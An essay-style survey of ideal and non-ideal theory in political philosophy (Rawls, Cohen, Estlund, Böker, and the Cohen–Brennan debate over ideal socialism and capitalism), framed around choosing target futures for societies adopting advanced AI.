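# Ideal and non-ideal theory in choosing desirable futures under advanced technology

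## What are ideal theory, non-ideal theory and a target future?

Ideal theory is the part of political philosophy concerned with what a just or good society would be like if people complied with its rules and circumstances were favourable. Non-ideal theory concerns what to do when people do not fully comply or circumstances are unfavourable. Most of the debate about the two is academic, but anyone with influence over how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) enters society has to choose between them in practice. A legislator, or the head of a company that builds AI systems, needs some idea of the society the technology should lead to, and any such idea depends on assumptions about how people will behave. For example, a future in which machines do most of the work may look excellent if their owners share the proceeds, but much worse if they do not.

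A target future is a state of the world that someone describes and then uses as an aim when deciding what to do now. Two people can favour different target futures because they have different values, or because they share the same values but one imagines better people than the other does. These two kinds of disagreement look much alike from the outside.

### Compliance and circumstances

The modern form of the distinction comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published in 1971). Rawls mainly seeks principles for a society under what he calls strict compliance, in which everyone acts justly and does their part in upholding just institutions. Everyone in such a "well-ordered" society accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do, and the basic institutions generally satisfy those principles and are known to do so. Rawls also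 assumes favourable circumstances, which Laura Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, explains as enough economic and social development for a society to be able to realise justice.

If either assumption fails, the problem belongs to non-ideal theory, which Rawls divides into two parts. The first covers adjustments to natural limits and historical accidents, such as the lesser liberty of children. The second covers responses to injustice, such as punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution and compensation. Rawls concedes that these are the urgent problems, the ones people face in everyday life, but he starts with ideal theory because he believes it gives the only basis for understanding the rest systematically.

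A tax rule shows the difference. Suppose that a country's residents earn 400 million in total and the government needs 100 million. If everyone reports honestly, a rate of 25 per cent is enough, the form can fit on one page, and nobody has to check the accounts. Now suppose that people hide a quarter of all income. The same rate brings in only 75 million. The government can raise the rate on declared income to about 33 per cent, which makes honest taxpayers cover for the evaders, or it can have employers withhold the tax, hire inspectors and fine cheats, all of which costs money. Such enforcement would be a needless burden if everyone were honest, but a tax code without it would encourage evasion where many people are not. Unfavourable circumstances are a separate problem from dishonesty. Where most people farm for their own use and keep no records, even an honest taxpayer could not say what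 she had earned.

The line between ideal and non-ideal theory is less sharp than it looks. Rawls says that even a well-ordered society in favourable circumstances must regulate liberty of conscience for the sake of public order, but a few pages later he places the same regulation in the non-ideal part of his theory, as a response to natural limitations. The inconsistency is minor, but it shows that circumstances can be more or less favourable and that his ideal already includes some of the fixed constraints of human life.

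Full compliance, the assumption that everyone follows the rules of the society in question, is also weaker than it sounds. As Rawls describes them, the members of a well-ordered society may still make excessive demands on one another, and self-interest may still make it necessary for them to watch each other, but they share a point of view from which to settle their claims. He also allows for some rule-breaking. In a stable scheme, people comply more or less regularly, and when someone breaks a rule, there are forces that restore the scheme.

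### Three meanings of the distinction

Philosophers who argue about ideal theory often talk past each other, and Valentini attributes this to their using the same name for three contrasts.

The distinction between full and partial compliance raises the question of what a person owes when others don't do their part, which Valentini examines through three cases. Sandra is rich in an unjust society and gives away her fair share, meaning the amount that would end poverty if everyone else gave theirs. Nobody else does. She could give much more at little cost to herself, and many people would think that she ought to. Hugh campaigns for reform five hours a week, which is his fair share. The campaign needs more people, not more hours from existing campaigners, so it is doubtful that he owes any more. Jason could protest against the unjust imprisonment of an activist, but he would be alone, change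 nothing and only bring hostility on himself, so perhaps he owes less than his share. Valentini doubts that any single principle covers all three cases and suggests that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power, though what this requires depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. The cases are stylised and appeal to intuition, but they do seem enough to establish that knowing each person's share under full compliance does not settle what anyone should do when others don't do theirs.

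Utopian and realistic theories differ over which facts about the world and human beings may limit what a theorist proposes as just. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher and longtime critic of Rawls, holds that the fundamental principles of justice depend on no facts. Rawls takes moderate scarcity and limited altruism as given, since without them people would have few conflicting claims to settle. In later work he looks for a "realistic utopia", the best society possible for people with ordinary human psychology. Political realists want theory to account for far more facts, including greed and corruptibility, and many put peace and order ahead of justice.

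Valentini gives an example in which ideal justice requires the rich to give 60 per cent of their income to the poor. Hardly anyone will do that. A theorist who takes selfishness into account may recommend 1 per cent, which people might actually give, but anyone who then treats 1 per cent as the standard will no longer see how far the rich fall short of justice. Following Joseph Carens, she concludes that the right amount of idealisation depends on the question. A standard for judging should take few facts into account, and a prescription that has to work should include more. This seems right, but someone choosing a target future wants both a standard and a workable prescription. It is therefore sensible to keep both figures, with 60 per cent as the standard and 1 per cent as the prescription.

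End-state theory describes a long-term goal, while transitional theory concerns the steps towards it. Rawls treats the perfectly just society as an aim for social reform, so on his view the steps depend on the goal. Amartya Sen and others deny that reformers need such a goal.

The three contrasts matter at different points in choosing a future. Compliance matters when someone compares two ideal societies, such as the ideal socialism and ideal capitalism over which Cohen and Jason Brennan disagree, because the comparison is of little use if it assumes that citizens obey the rules in one society but behave like ordinary people in the other. It also matters for proposals to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because a state or company may keep a rule only as long as its rivals do. The contrast between utopian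 and realistic theory bears on how much of human nature to treat as fixed, and on whether a new technology changes that. The contrast between end states and transitions matters once a description of a good society becomes a target.

A theory can be ideal in one of these senses and not in another. Rawls's theory assumes full compliance and describes an end state, but it falls somewhere in the middle of the scale from utopian to realistic, since Cohen thinks it relies too much on facts and the realists think it relies on them too little. Jacob Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, avoids this difficulty by defining ideal theory minimally, as any theorising that aims to characterise ideal or perfect justice. That definition works well for surveying a literature with so much disagreement. The older definition has an advantage for choosing a future, because it includes compliance and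 circumstances, so anyone who uses it has to state their assumptions about both.

### What can be idealised

An author can describe at least four elements of a society as better or worse, and can idealise one while leaving the others unchanged, so the question "How idealistic is this proposal?" is too coarse.

The first is the institutional arrangement, meaning a society's rules about property, power, law and decisions, as distinct from the motives of the people under them. Rawls's "basic structure" is a near equivalent, and includes the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements. His examples are the legal protection of freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. He admits that the concept's boundaries are vague, and warns that his principles may be irrelevant to the informal conventions and customs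 of everyday life.

Compliance is easy to confuse with motive. A surgeon may declare all her income and pay a steep tax on it without complaint, yet refuse to take on extra operations unless the hospital doubles her fee, all without breaking a rule. Whether people behave like her depends on what Cohen calls an ethos, the shared motives and habits that guide people's choices where the rules leave them free. His best-known objection to Rawls concerns cases like this. According to Ben Laurence's *Justice in Theory and Practice* (2023), Cohen grants that paying talented people more may be necessary to get them to produce, and may be good policy. But he denies that this makes the resulting inequality just, since it is necessary only because the talented are selfish. One may doubt his verdict and still accept the distinction between compliance and motive. Two societies could have identical laws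 and obey them perfectly, yet differ greatly in how people live because their ethos differs.

The remaining element is material resources. For Rawls, favourable circumstances mean enough resources for just institutions to work, and he still assumes moderate scarcity. A writer who assumes abundance idealises further than Rawls did, even if the people in the story are as selfish as people are now. This assumption is easy to miss because it does not require portraying people as better than they are.

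Two working terms, which are not established vocabulary in political philosophy, help to keep track of these choices. A fully ideal state, or full utopia, is a society in which both the institutions and the people are as good as they could conceivably be, with the best possible rules, compliance and ethos. A partly ideal state idealises some elements, usually the institutions, and leaves others, usually people's motives, as they would realistically be. Two fully ideal states may differ in wealth, so anyone who ranks them should say whether the ranking depends on that difference.

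By this standard, Rawls's perfectly just society is only partly ideal. Its institutions are just and its citizens comply with them out of a real sense of justice, but they have competing aims, want larger shares for themselves and live with moderate scarcity. This is slightly odd, because the term "ideal theory" comes from Rawls's own theory. Critics who agree on every detail of his society may still disagree about how ideal it is, with some calling it hopelessly utopian and others a concession to selfishness.

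The elements are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Rawls says that how prone people are to injustice depends in large part on their institutions. If so, improving the laws also changes people's motives to some extent, and a designer cannot treat those motives as fixed.

### Which state is best, which to aim at, and what to do next

People who discuss the future of a society tend to conflate three questions: which state of society would be best, which state we should aim at, and what we should do next. Barrett separates the first two by examining whether ideal theory provides a benchmark for judging which states of society are more just than others, and then whether it provides a target for long-term reform. A description of an ideal society could be a good benchmark but a bad target, or the reverse.

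Cohen cares mostly about the first question. He thinks political philosophy is concerned with what to think about justice, even where the answer makes no difference to practice. Laurence sets out an argument by David Estlund that separates the two questions further. People may be able to act justly but unwilling to, out of selfishness or racial bias, and Estlund thinks it perverse to adjust the principles of justice to fit such dispositions. But if the dispositions are widespread and lasting, an attempt to build the just society would fail, perhaps disastrously, so the true theory of justice could be one that nobody should try to put into practice. Laurence replies that people are entitled to hope for a just society unless there is conclusive evidence that it is impossible, and that a theory should be practicable as well as sound if it can be both. This is a fair objection about whether hopelessness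 counts against a theory, but it gives nobody a reason to aim for a society they know they cannot reach. The natural candidate for an aim is then the best feasible state, meaning the best society that people could reach from here and that would then last. It may be quite unlike the best society they can describe.

The third question can have a different answer from the first two. Rawls imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree by treaty to keep them as slaves instead. He judges this less unjust than the old custom, since the citizens of every city risk capture, provided that the slavery is not hereditary and the treatment not too severe. The treaty is defensible as a next step for those cities, but it would have no place in a picture of the best society. Nor is it a sensible aim, because exchanging prisoners would be better still, and Rawls expects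 that the cities would in time give up enslaving them.

A step towards a good aim can also be wrong to take. Valentini gives the example of a just social order that people could reach quickly only by starting a civil war, with much death and suffering. She adds that a small gain in justice now may prevent a larger one later, in which case taking the small gain would be a mistake.

The most common mistake is probably to go straight from the first question to the third. An official may picture a society in which nobody would misuse a powerful AI system, so there is no need to license such systems, inspect them or restrict who can use them. The best society may well be like that, but this is no reason to repeal the licensing rules next year, just as the honest country's one-page tax form is no reason for the country of evaders to dismiss its inspectors.

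## What separates a full utopia from a realistic one?

Rawls deliberately made his perfectly just society only partly ideal. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on international justice, he follows Jean-Jacques Rousseau in taking people as they are and laws as they might be, and he calls the result a realistic utopia. A full utopia changes the people as well as the laws. But "people as they are" could mean either people who behave as they do today or people with the same basic psychology who would behave quite differently under better laws.

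### People as they are, laws as they might be

As Böker notes in *The Concept of 'Realistic Utopia'*, Rawls takes as given people's moral and psychological nature and how it works within a framework of institutions, but he allows that present institutions and preferences can change. Within those limits, he looks for an achievable social world free of unjust war, oppression, religious persecution and slavery. He hopes this picture will reconcile people to their political condition by showing that human nature does not rule out a decent world.

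The society must also last, and Rawls wants citizens to support its institutions because they think them just. If two religious groups instead tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win a fight, the peace ends when one of them grows. Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* that people who grow up under just institutions, and see others doing their part, will usually come to want to do theirs.

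Rawls idealises people by assuming a level of compliance that few if any existing societies have. He cannot infer it from how people behave now, so he relies on a prediction about how they would behave after a just upbringing. The prediction is plausible for many rules, since most people pick up the habits of those around them, but less certain for rules that demand a large sacrifice, such as paying a high tax when nobody can check. If the prediction is wrong, his account might still describe justice correctly, but the society it describes would not be realistic in his own sense.

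### Three levels of idealised people

Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, separates two assumptions often called ideal theory: that everyone complies with the principles of justice, and that everyone is completely virtuous. Adding ordinary human behavior gives a scale with three levels. People are morally perfect at the top, compliant but otherwise ordinary in the middle, and ordinary and only partly compliant at the bottom.

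Suppose a town of 1,000 households has 200,000 litres of water a day during a drought. Morally perfect residents would need no ration. They might use 120 litres per household on average, and a family that needed 300 for a sick child would take it. Ordinary residents who always follow the rules would need a limit of 200 litres per household. They would keep to it, but many would use whatever was left of their ration on their lawns, and the family with the sick child would have to apply for an exemption. If one household in five secretly uses 400 litres and the rest use their full 200, the town consumes 240,000 litres a day and runs short, so the council also needs meters and fines.

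Full utopia belongs at the top of this scale and Rawls's realistic utopia in the middle. The citizens Rawls imagines do somewhat better than the middle level requires, because they have a sense of justice. A society at the bottom level can still be partly ideal if it has the best rules for people who sometimes break them.

Moral perfection is different from perfect obedience. Estlund points out that morality might sometimes forbid following a rule, for example when a duty to a loved one outweighs it. A morally perfect father in the rationed town might use the extra water before his exemption came through.

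How much virtue the middle level requires depends on the rules. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, borrows a scheme from Carens in which people earn money in ordinary markets, the state redistributes it until all incomes are equal, and every citizen has a duty to earn as much as she can before tax. In a community of 1,000 households, a household that earned an extra 1,000 would keep 1. Hardly anyone would work harder for that money, so people would have to do it because they thought they should. They could still want more for themselves, as Estlund says, so they are not saints. But full compliance with this duty would require far more virtue than full compliance with an income tax. Anyone who says that a proposal assumes "only" compliance therefore also needs to say which rules people comply with.

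Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends anarchism and distrusts ideal theory, makes a related distinction in *Confessions of a Utopophobe* (2016) between perfection theory and strict compliance theory. Perfection theory, which he explains as a combination of Valentini's utopian theory and her end-state theory, describes a perfect society. Strict compliance theory judges principles by what would happen if everyone followed them. For example, a strict compliance theorist can compare a country where everyone obeys a law that assigns jobs by caste with one where everyone obeys a law of open competition for jobs, without having to think either one is perfect. Because the theorist assumes full obedience in both countries, any difference between them comes from the principles.

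Full utopia comes from perfection theory, as does Cohen's picture of socialism as a camping trip among friends. Rawls assumes strict compliance when choosing between principles, then presents the resulting society as a goal. Some readers therefore treat his theory as a picture of perfection, although he leaves much of human selfishness in place.

### Cohen on facts and principles

G.A. Cohen thinks facts about people have no role in the foundations of justice. According to *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, he is arguing against the dominant view in political philosophy, that facts such as those about human psychology help to justify even fundamental principles. Cohen replies that a principle can depend on a fact only because it also depends on a deeper principle that does not depend on any fact. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the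 Facts (ch.6)* (2009) reports that he means this to hold for anyone's principles, correct or not, provided that she clearly grasps what they are and why she holds them.

Rossi, in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, disputes Cohen's view but sets out his example about promises. Someone believes that people should keep their promises because others can carry out their projects only if people keep their promises to them. Cohen's first premise is that something must explain why this fact supports her principle. His second is that the explanation includes a more ultimate principle, which she would still hold if the fact were false. In this example, the more ultimate principle might be that people should help one another pursue their projects, which she could believe even if broken promises upset nobody's plans. If that principle rests on a further fact, one can ask the same question again,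 but the third premise, as Crooked Timber sets it out, is that the questions soon end at a principle that depends on no fact.

The first premise is hard to deny, since without it any fact could support any principle. The second is less certain. A principle such as "if keeping promises helps people carry out their projects, keep your promises" would still hold if keeping promises did not help them, but it only restates the inference that needed explaining. Cohen needs a principle with more content. The promise example supplies one, but a single example does not show that there always is one.

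Ypi (2012) disputes the claim that the questions come to an end. She compares Cohen's search for deeper principles with Plato's theory of Forms, which faces an old objection called the Third Man. If all large things are large because of a Form of Largeness, and that Form is itself large, then a further Form must explain what it shares with the other large things, and so on without end. The comparison does not prove that moral reasons go on forever, and in practice people run out of them quickly. But a person may stop because she is tired or has no more to say, so stopping does not show that she has reached a principle free of facts.

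Even if Cohen's argument is sound, it would not show that the best society must consist of unselfish people. His thesis is about the structure of justification. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003) explains that the thesis is neutral between the main theories of what morality is, and is not an account of how people come to hold their principles. In *Cohen to the Rescue!*, Pogge (2008) distinguishes principles that mention facts in their content from principles that apply only if certain facts hold, and thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles of the first kind. "Help others as far as you can without ruining your own life" could be such a principle. It may rest on no fact, yet what it requires of a particular person depends heavily on facts about her. In *Rawls and Cohen on Facts and Principles*, Kurtulmus (2009) goes further, arguing that Rawls does not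 reject Cohen's thesis and that the thesis does not damage Rawls's method.

Cohen does think facts matter when a society chooses what he calls rules of regulation. He distinguishes these from principles of justice, because a society adopts them after weighing justice against other values such as stability and efficiency. He thinks Rawls has mistaken good rules of regulation for justice itself. Even without settling that dispute, we can use Cohen's argument to examine each part of a realistic ideal. For instance, higher pay for surgeons who would otherwise work less is justified only because it gets patients treated. It would no longer be needed if surgeons became more generous or a machine could operate as well as they do.

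### Estlund on what people will not do

Estlund argues that people's unwillingness to do what a principle requires does not count against the principle. He takes no position on the broader question of whether the deepest principles depend on any facts. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, but he denies that this exempts people from actions they are merely unlikely to take. He says, for example, that he will almost certainly not dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he could do it easily. A very low probability therefore does not show that someone is unable to act, or even that acting would be hard. This seems right, and it is enough to answer someone who objects only that people will never do what a theory of justice asks.

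Critics who appeal to human nature usually mean that people cannot bring themselves to act. Estlund says that a person is able to do something if and only if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. He gives the example of Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside. Bill has no phobia or compulsion and wishes he had more willpower, but he is so selfish that he cannot fully will himself to wrap the rubbish and leave it at the kerb. He would succeed if he tried and kept trying, and few people would accept his selfishness as an excuse. Estlund then supposes that Nina, Kim and eventually everyone on Earth make the same plea. Since each case is the same as Bill's, selfishness excuses none of them, even if all humans share it.

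The verdict on Bill is convincing, but his duty takes little effort to fulfil. The same verdict is less obvious for someone who cannot bring herself to work as hard as she can for forty years to benefit strangers. The definition of ability is also a problem. A man with a severe fear of open spaces might well reach the shops if he tried and did not give up, so by this definition he is able to go. Estlund sets clinical cases aside and allows that some of them may cancel a duty. But then the definition does not separate Bill from the man with the phobia. The difference rests on the moral judgement that selfishness is a fault and a phobia is not. This does not yet give an argument against the view that a parent's preference for her own child is closer to the phobia than to selfishness.

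Estlund accepts that a supposed duty can be too demanding to be a real one. J. Donald Moon objected that under Carens's scheme, a composer whose music nobody buys would be failing in his duty. Carens then revised the scheme so that people must contribute to the common good, but not necessarily as much as they can. Estlund denies that this is a concession to human nature. He argues that the composer may compose because it is reasonable for him to care about music, whether or not he could bring himself to stop. If a natural tendency were enough to cancel a duty, a natural tendency to cruelty would make cruelty permissible. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a tendency is permissible because it is natural. But if almost everyone who sincerely tries to live by a principle gives up, that is some evidence that the principle is too demanding, even if giving up is not an excuse in itself.

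Anyone who accepts Estlund's conclusion still has to decide what to do about people like Bill. Estlund uses Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's case of Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to accept a book review and write it, but who will never write it if he accepts. Many people think he should decline. Likewise, a doctor ought to make an incision and sew it up, but she should not make it if she is going to leave the patient open. A society may similarly have a duty to set up Carens's scheme and comply with it, and yet be wrong to set it up because its citizens will not comply. Estlund distinguishes an institutional principle, which requires people to set up an institution and comply with it, from an institutional proposal, which recommends setting it up. He considers a proposal worthless if it ignores how people will behave.

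A full utopia used as a principle, rather than as a thought experiment, implies criticism of people who fall short of it. For example, "People ought to be honest, and then to do without locks" implies criticism of a town full of thieves, while "If people were honest, shops would need no locks" does not.

### Galston and the limits of political possibility

William Galston, an American political theorist, speaks for realists who want theorists to ask less of people from the start. He thinks that even Rawls expects too much, and that theory meant to guide action has to respect what is politically possible. In a 2010 passage that Estlund quotes, Galston reports the realists' complaint that the usual theory is utopian in the wrong way, because people could not achieve its ideal even in the best circumstances. They argue that calm never lasts long in politics and conflict can always return, so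 the longing for a world beyond politics is "at best diversionary, at worst destructive".

Estlund answers realist complaints like this by saying that he never claimed people would do what justice requires. Rawls cannot give that answer, because he presents his society as one that people could achieve and as a goal for reform. Evidence that citizens of decent, stable countries still cheat on a large scale would therefore count against Rawls's utopia but not Estlund's, even though Rawls's is the more cautious of the two.

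Realists also have to decide how much human failure to accept. The most realistic theory, Estlund remarks, would recommend that people do exactly what they already do, so a writer who criticises voters for being selfish or ill-informed has already departed from it. Estlund uses the example of prisons to show that accepting failure involves a series of decisions. A theorist who accepts that some people will commit crimes can ask how prisons should work if guards and inmates behave as they should. If she also accepts that some guards will be brutal, she has to ask what to do about them. The bottom level of the scale contains many such stopping points, and an author who claims to describe "real people" has chosen one of them.

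Huemer also objects that ideal theory tempts philosophers to wildly exaggerate moral virtues and to propose norms on which no specific agent can act. The second problem matters to anyone in office, since no minister can carry out the instruction that everyone should stop being selfish. Estlund discusses a similar worry through the example of a teenager who is late for school because he preens in front of the mirror every morning. His parents may be unable to get him there on time, but the school asks this of the boy, who could easily do it. Similarly, everyone can obey a rule against nepotism, even though nobody can make everyone obey it.

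Estlund is right about whose duty it is. But a legislator choosing rules is in the same position as the parents, who have to plan for a boy who will be late. Huemer would rather start from firm intuitions about concrete cases and argue by analogy. That method does not by itself favour the realists, since Estlund's example of Bill and his rubbish uses it too.

### Böker's three types

Böker thinks both sides are wrong about where the danger in utopias lies. Her three types of realistic utopia differ in what their authors are realistic about. A Type I utopia stays within what is possible here and now, so its author would not describe a world in which nobody sleeps. A Type II utopia adds a route from the present to the goal, so its author could describe that world if pills that replaced sleep were already under development. A Type III utopia places no limits on the content or the route. Its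 author is realistic about people's ability to conceive of a perfect society at all, and so does not claim final validity for any vision.

Böker counts Rawls as Type I and accuses him of circularity. He wants a realistic utopia to extend people's sense of what is politically possible, but he also restricts it to arrangements that we can understand, act on, approve and endorse. What people can endorse now depends on the society they live in, including who has power in it. Rawls wanted to keep power from shaping the ideal, but Böker thinks this restriction lets power shape it indirectly. Beliefs about fixed limits are also often wrong. She notes that a few decades ago, people might have taken it for granted that a baby born more than three months early could not survive. This example supports caution about calling a limit permanent. But it concerns biology, and nothing comparable is known about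 selfishness, so it gives no reason to expect the limits set by selfishness to change.

Böker's examples of Type II are the political theorist George Lawson, who wants a continuing dialogue between vision and political reality, and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who looks for workable intermediate stages in the move away from capitalism. She objects that a planned route does not protect against tyranny, since a dictator with a vision and a detailed schedule may impose more on people than one with only a vision. She also doubts Wright's claim that enduring institutions have lasted because of their virtues, since powerful interests may have kept them in place.

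Her own proposal, Type III, is an open-ended process in which many utopias compete on equal terms within a plural democracy. Each utopia can be as radical and impractical as its author likes, because its rivals keep it from being taken for the perfect society. She recommends strong protection of free speech, support for literature and the arts, and public forums where citizens have to justify their values to people who do not share them. She admits that real forums fall short of this because they hold few people, governments usually organise and control them, and they must eventually reach a decision.

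Böker's types do not depend on how far a writer idealises people. A writer may describe a society of morally perfect people and still be a realist in Böker's third sense, provided that she offers it as one vision among several. This answers the fear that utopian thinking must end in tyranny, at least where a plural public already exists. Public discussion of these visions is still not neutral, because Böker assumes that free expression and autonomy are core values of modern societies. A utopia without them could enter the discussion but could not replace it. The discussion also does not rank the visions. After citizens have heard ten accounts of the good society, their parliament still has to set a tax rate, and some accounts will support a higher rate than others.

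## How should two ideal societies be compared?

G. A. Cohen and Jason Brennan each describe a society of kind people, and each thinks his own is better. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), Cohen starts from a camping trip on which people share their equipment. Brennan, an American philosopher who defends markets, replies in *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014) with a village of cartoon animals who own shops and farms. Their dispute is a good test of whether anyone can rank two ideal societies, and it helps show what a fair ranking must hold equal.

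### Cohen's camping trip

In an extract printed in the New Statesman (2009) shortly before the book came out, Cohen describes a group of people who go camping with pots, fishing rods, canoes and decks of cards. Some of the items are privately owned, but the group controls them together during the trip, and everyone understands who will use what and when. One person fishes, another cooks, and someone who hates cooking may do all the washing up instead. Everybody has roughly the same chance to flourish and relax, provided they do what they can to help the others do the same.

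Cohen then imagines the trip run as a market, with campers charging each other for the use of a potato knife. He thinks most people would hate this, mainly because it lacks fellowship, but also because the campers would waste time bargaining. Harry, who is good at fishing, wants better fish than the others. Sylvia finds an apple tree and won't share the apples unless she gets less work or more room in the tent. Leslie was born with a knack for cracking nuts and wants to charge for explaining how. Morgan finds a pond that his father stocked thirty years ago and expects to eat better because of it. The other campers reject all four claims, which resemble common defences of unequal incomes that appeal to talent, discovery, skill and inheritance.

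Cohen draws two principles from the trip, equality of opportunity and community. Joshi, in *Why Not Socialism*, shows how much Cohen's kind of equality demands by comparing it with weaker kinds. A law against women owning property violates even the weakest. A stronger principle also rules out worse schooling for poor children. Cohen's principle also requires cancelling inborn advantages, because people don't choose their genes any more than they choose their parents.

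Community means that people care about one another, and care that they do. It rules out some inequalities that equality of opportunity would allow. In an example from *Skepticism about unconstrained utopianism* (Hall 2016), twelve campers draw straws for six comfortable one-person trailers. They all have the same chance, but the winners leave the losers to a discomfort they don't share. Cohen, quoted in Mises Daily, makes the same point about money. Two people cannot enjoy full community if one makes and keeps ten times as much as the other, because the poorer one faces difficulties that the richer one could ease but doesn't.

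Cohen thinks a camping trip should be socialist, but he does not infer from this that a whole society should be. He says that the two differ in too many ways for that, and that the useful question is which differences matter. Ellen Meiksins Wood, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, reports that he sees the main obstacle as one of design, because nobody yet knows how to organise a large economy on the campers' principles. He therefore concludes only that socialism is desirable, and leaves open whether it is feasible.

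### Brennan's village and the like-with-like rule

Brennan's reply is a parody that follows Cohen almost paragraph by paragraph. He posted much of it as *The Mickey Mouse Clubhouse Village* on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Minnie Mouse owns a hair bow factory and shop, Clarabelle Cow owns a muffin factory, and Donald Duck has a farm. The villagers share their parks and racetracks, trade with one another, work hard, and readily help anyone in need. Brennan says they live by five principles: voluntary community, mutual respect, reciprocity, social justice and beneficence. Then some of them turn socialist. Donald seizes the farmland and causes a famine that kills tens of millions, and Goofy opens labour camps.

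Brennan admits that this is a trick and says he deliberately gave his argument the same flaws as Cohen's. The main flaw, he writes in *The Mickey Mouse Clubhouse and Philosophy* (2014), is that Cohen compares socialism among more or less morally perfect people with capitalism among people as they are. The two stories together contain four societies.

| | Kind people | Greedy or cruel people |
|---|---|---|
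| **Shared property** | Cohen's camping trip | Donald's famine and Goofy's camps |
| **Private property** | Brennan's village | Harry, Sylvia, Leslie and Morgan |

Cohen asks his readers to choose between the top left and the bottom right, which differ in both property and motives. Most readers will prefer the camping trip, but they cannot tell whether they like the sharing or the kindness. Brennan's parody has the same fault, because it compares the other two corners. To learn anything about property, one has to compare two societies in the same column, where motives are the same. *Is Market Society Intrinsically Repugnant?* describes another misleading camping trip, which becomes more and more repugnant as the campers turn from anarchism to democracy, though few people would take that as a good argument against democracy.

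Cohen has a partial defence. Gilabert (2023), in *Comparing Socialism and Capitalism*, points out that the campers have the same psychology as everyone else, and that the trip brings out its better side. *The Socialist Camping Trip Model* likewise denies that Cohen relies on morally perfect people. If sharing makes people kinder and markets make them greedier, then motives are partly an effect of the property system, and it would be wrong to hold them constant when comparing the two systems. But this needs evidence, and the story provides none, since Cohen simply makes Harry and Sylvia greedy. Joshi also has a counterexample to Cohen's view that markets are repugnant in themselves. Two friends receive an apple and a banana, and they swap because each prefers the other's fruit. This is a market exchange that involves no greed.

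Wood thinks Cohen pays too much attention to motives. She argues that capitalists, however generous, pursue profit because their competitors will drive them out of business if they don't. This is also a problem for Brennan, who leaves most of this pressure out of his village. Suppose Minnie sells bows for 5 and Daisy Duck opens a shop that sells equally good ones for 4. Nobody has behaved badly, but Minnie must now cut her costs, close her shop or live on her neighbours' help. The villagers could keep buying from her out of kindness, but Brennan says it matters to Minnie that people buy her bows because they like them rather than as a favour. Competition therefore limits how much kind people can help each other in a market.

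### Does ideal capitalism win?

Even if Cohen's comparison is unfair, a fair one might not favour capitalism. Brennan claims that it would, concluding in *What the Mickey Mouse Club says about capitalism* (2014) that capitalism is better than socialism at every level, including the ideal one.

One of his reasons is that people are "project pursuers", who find meaning in long-term projects and often need lasting, exclusive control of things to carry them out. Willie the Giant wants a farm he can shape to his own ideas, and would not be content to plough a common field. Brennan compares him to an author who would rather write a book alone than by committee. This is a real consideration that doesn't depend on greed. Someone who plants an orchard has to wait years for fruit, and needs to know that her neighbours won't vote to dig it up before then.

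Brennan's other main reason is what he calls an essential asymmetry: "Capitalists allow socialism, but socialists forbid capitalism" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2024). Villagers who want a commune may pool their property and start one, but a socialist society would not let Minnie own a factory by herself. This is the Econlib (2014) reviewer's favorite argument in the book. In the comments below the review, Brennan predicts that if people could choose freely, utopia would be capitalist with pockets of socialism, because only a few would choose a commune.

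However, a society is not better simply because it permits more arrangements. In the same comments, a reader called Pajser objects that a slave owner may free his slaves and hire them for wages, while an employer under capitalism may not enslave his workers, yet nobody thinks slavery is better for that reason. He thinks we should judge a society by what it guarantees to everyone. Brennan replies that a legal guarantee matters only if it works, and that the villagers' way of life guarantees a decent minimum without force. That may be true, but how well the villagers live is a separate question from the asymmetry in what people may do.

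Socialists who are allowed to start a commune also get less than they want. Suppose that 50 of the village's 1,000 households form one and share everything equally, while other families pass factories on to their children. The 50 can treat one another as Cohen's campers do, but they still don't live in a socialist society. Cohen's principle of equality of opportunity applies to everyone in a society, and a child from the commune starts far behind the heir to a factory. Minnie would have a similar complaint if the campers let her run a shop but not own it, so neither side gives the other everything it wants.

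Hall objects that whether people may try out different kinds of property is a separate question from which kind is best. He also argues that kindness makes the village attractive, and that "be beneficent" is not part of any system of property rights. Brennan accuses Cohen of confusing an economic system with the motives of the people in it, but he needs the villagers' beneficence to ensure that everyone's needs are met. By his own rule, he is entitled to assume people as kind as Cohen's, but their kindness then cannot count in favour of capitalism, because both societies have it.

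### Gilabert's three comparisons

Gilabert, who is sympathetic to socialism, accepts that like should be compared with like, but thinks that Brennan's contrast between ideal and real is too simple. A realistic society could be one that exists or one that people could bring about, so he distinguishes at least three comparisons:

- ideal socialism with ideal capitalism
- actual socialist societies with actual capitalist ones, including the bad cases on both sides
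- the best feasible socialism with the best feasible capitalism.

Brennan concentrates on the first two and neglects the third. He claims that realistic capitalism "of some sort" is better than realistic socialism, and with that qualification he can choose the best version of capitalism. He does not do the same for socialism. His realistic examples of it are mostly communist Russia, China and Cambodia. Many socialists have wanted civil liberties and democracy, and Gilabert points out that Cohen never recommended central planning by an undemocratic state.

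Several proposals for market socialism belong in the third comparison. In David Schweickart's proposal, a democratic state leases firms to worker-run cooperatives. John Roemer would give every citizen an equal number of coupons to exchange for shares in firms. The shares pay dividends, but nobody can sell the coupons for cash, and they return to a common pool when their holder dies. Carens's scheme would equalize incomes after tax.

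The third comparison is the most important for anyone deciding what to do, but it has the weakest evidence. No country has tried coupon socialism, whereas a proposal to improve capitalism can often draw on evidence from a country that has tried something similar. People can easily judge an untested scheme too harshly, by relying on the Soviet Union's record, or too generously, by relying on its inventor's description. Gilabert's list of tasks is a reasonable safeguard. A critic of capitalism should state her principles and show that capitalism satisfies them badly, that a workable alternative would do better, and that people could reach it without unreasonable sacrifice.

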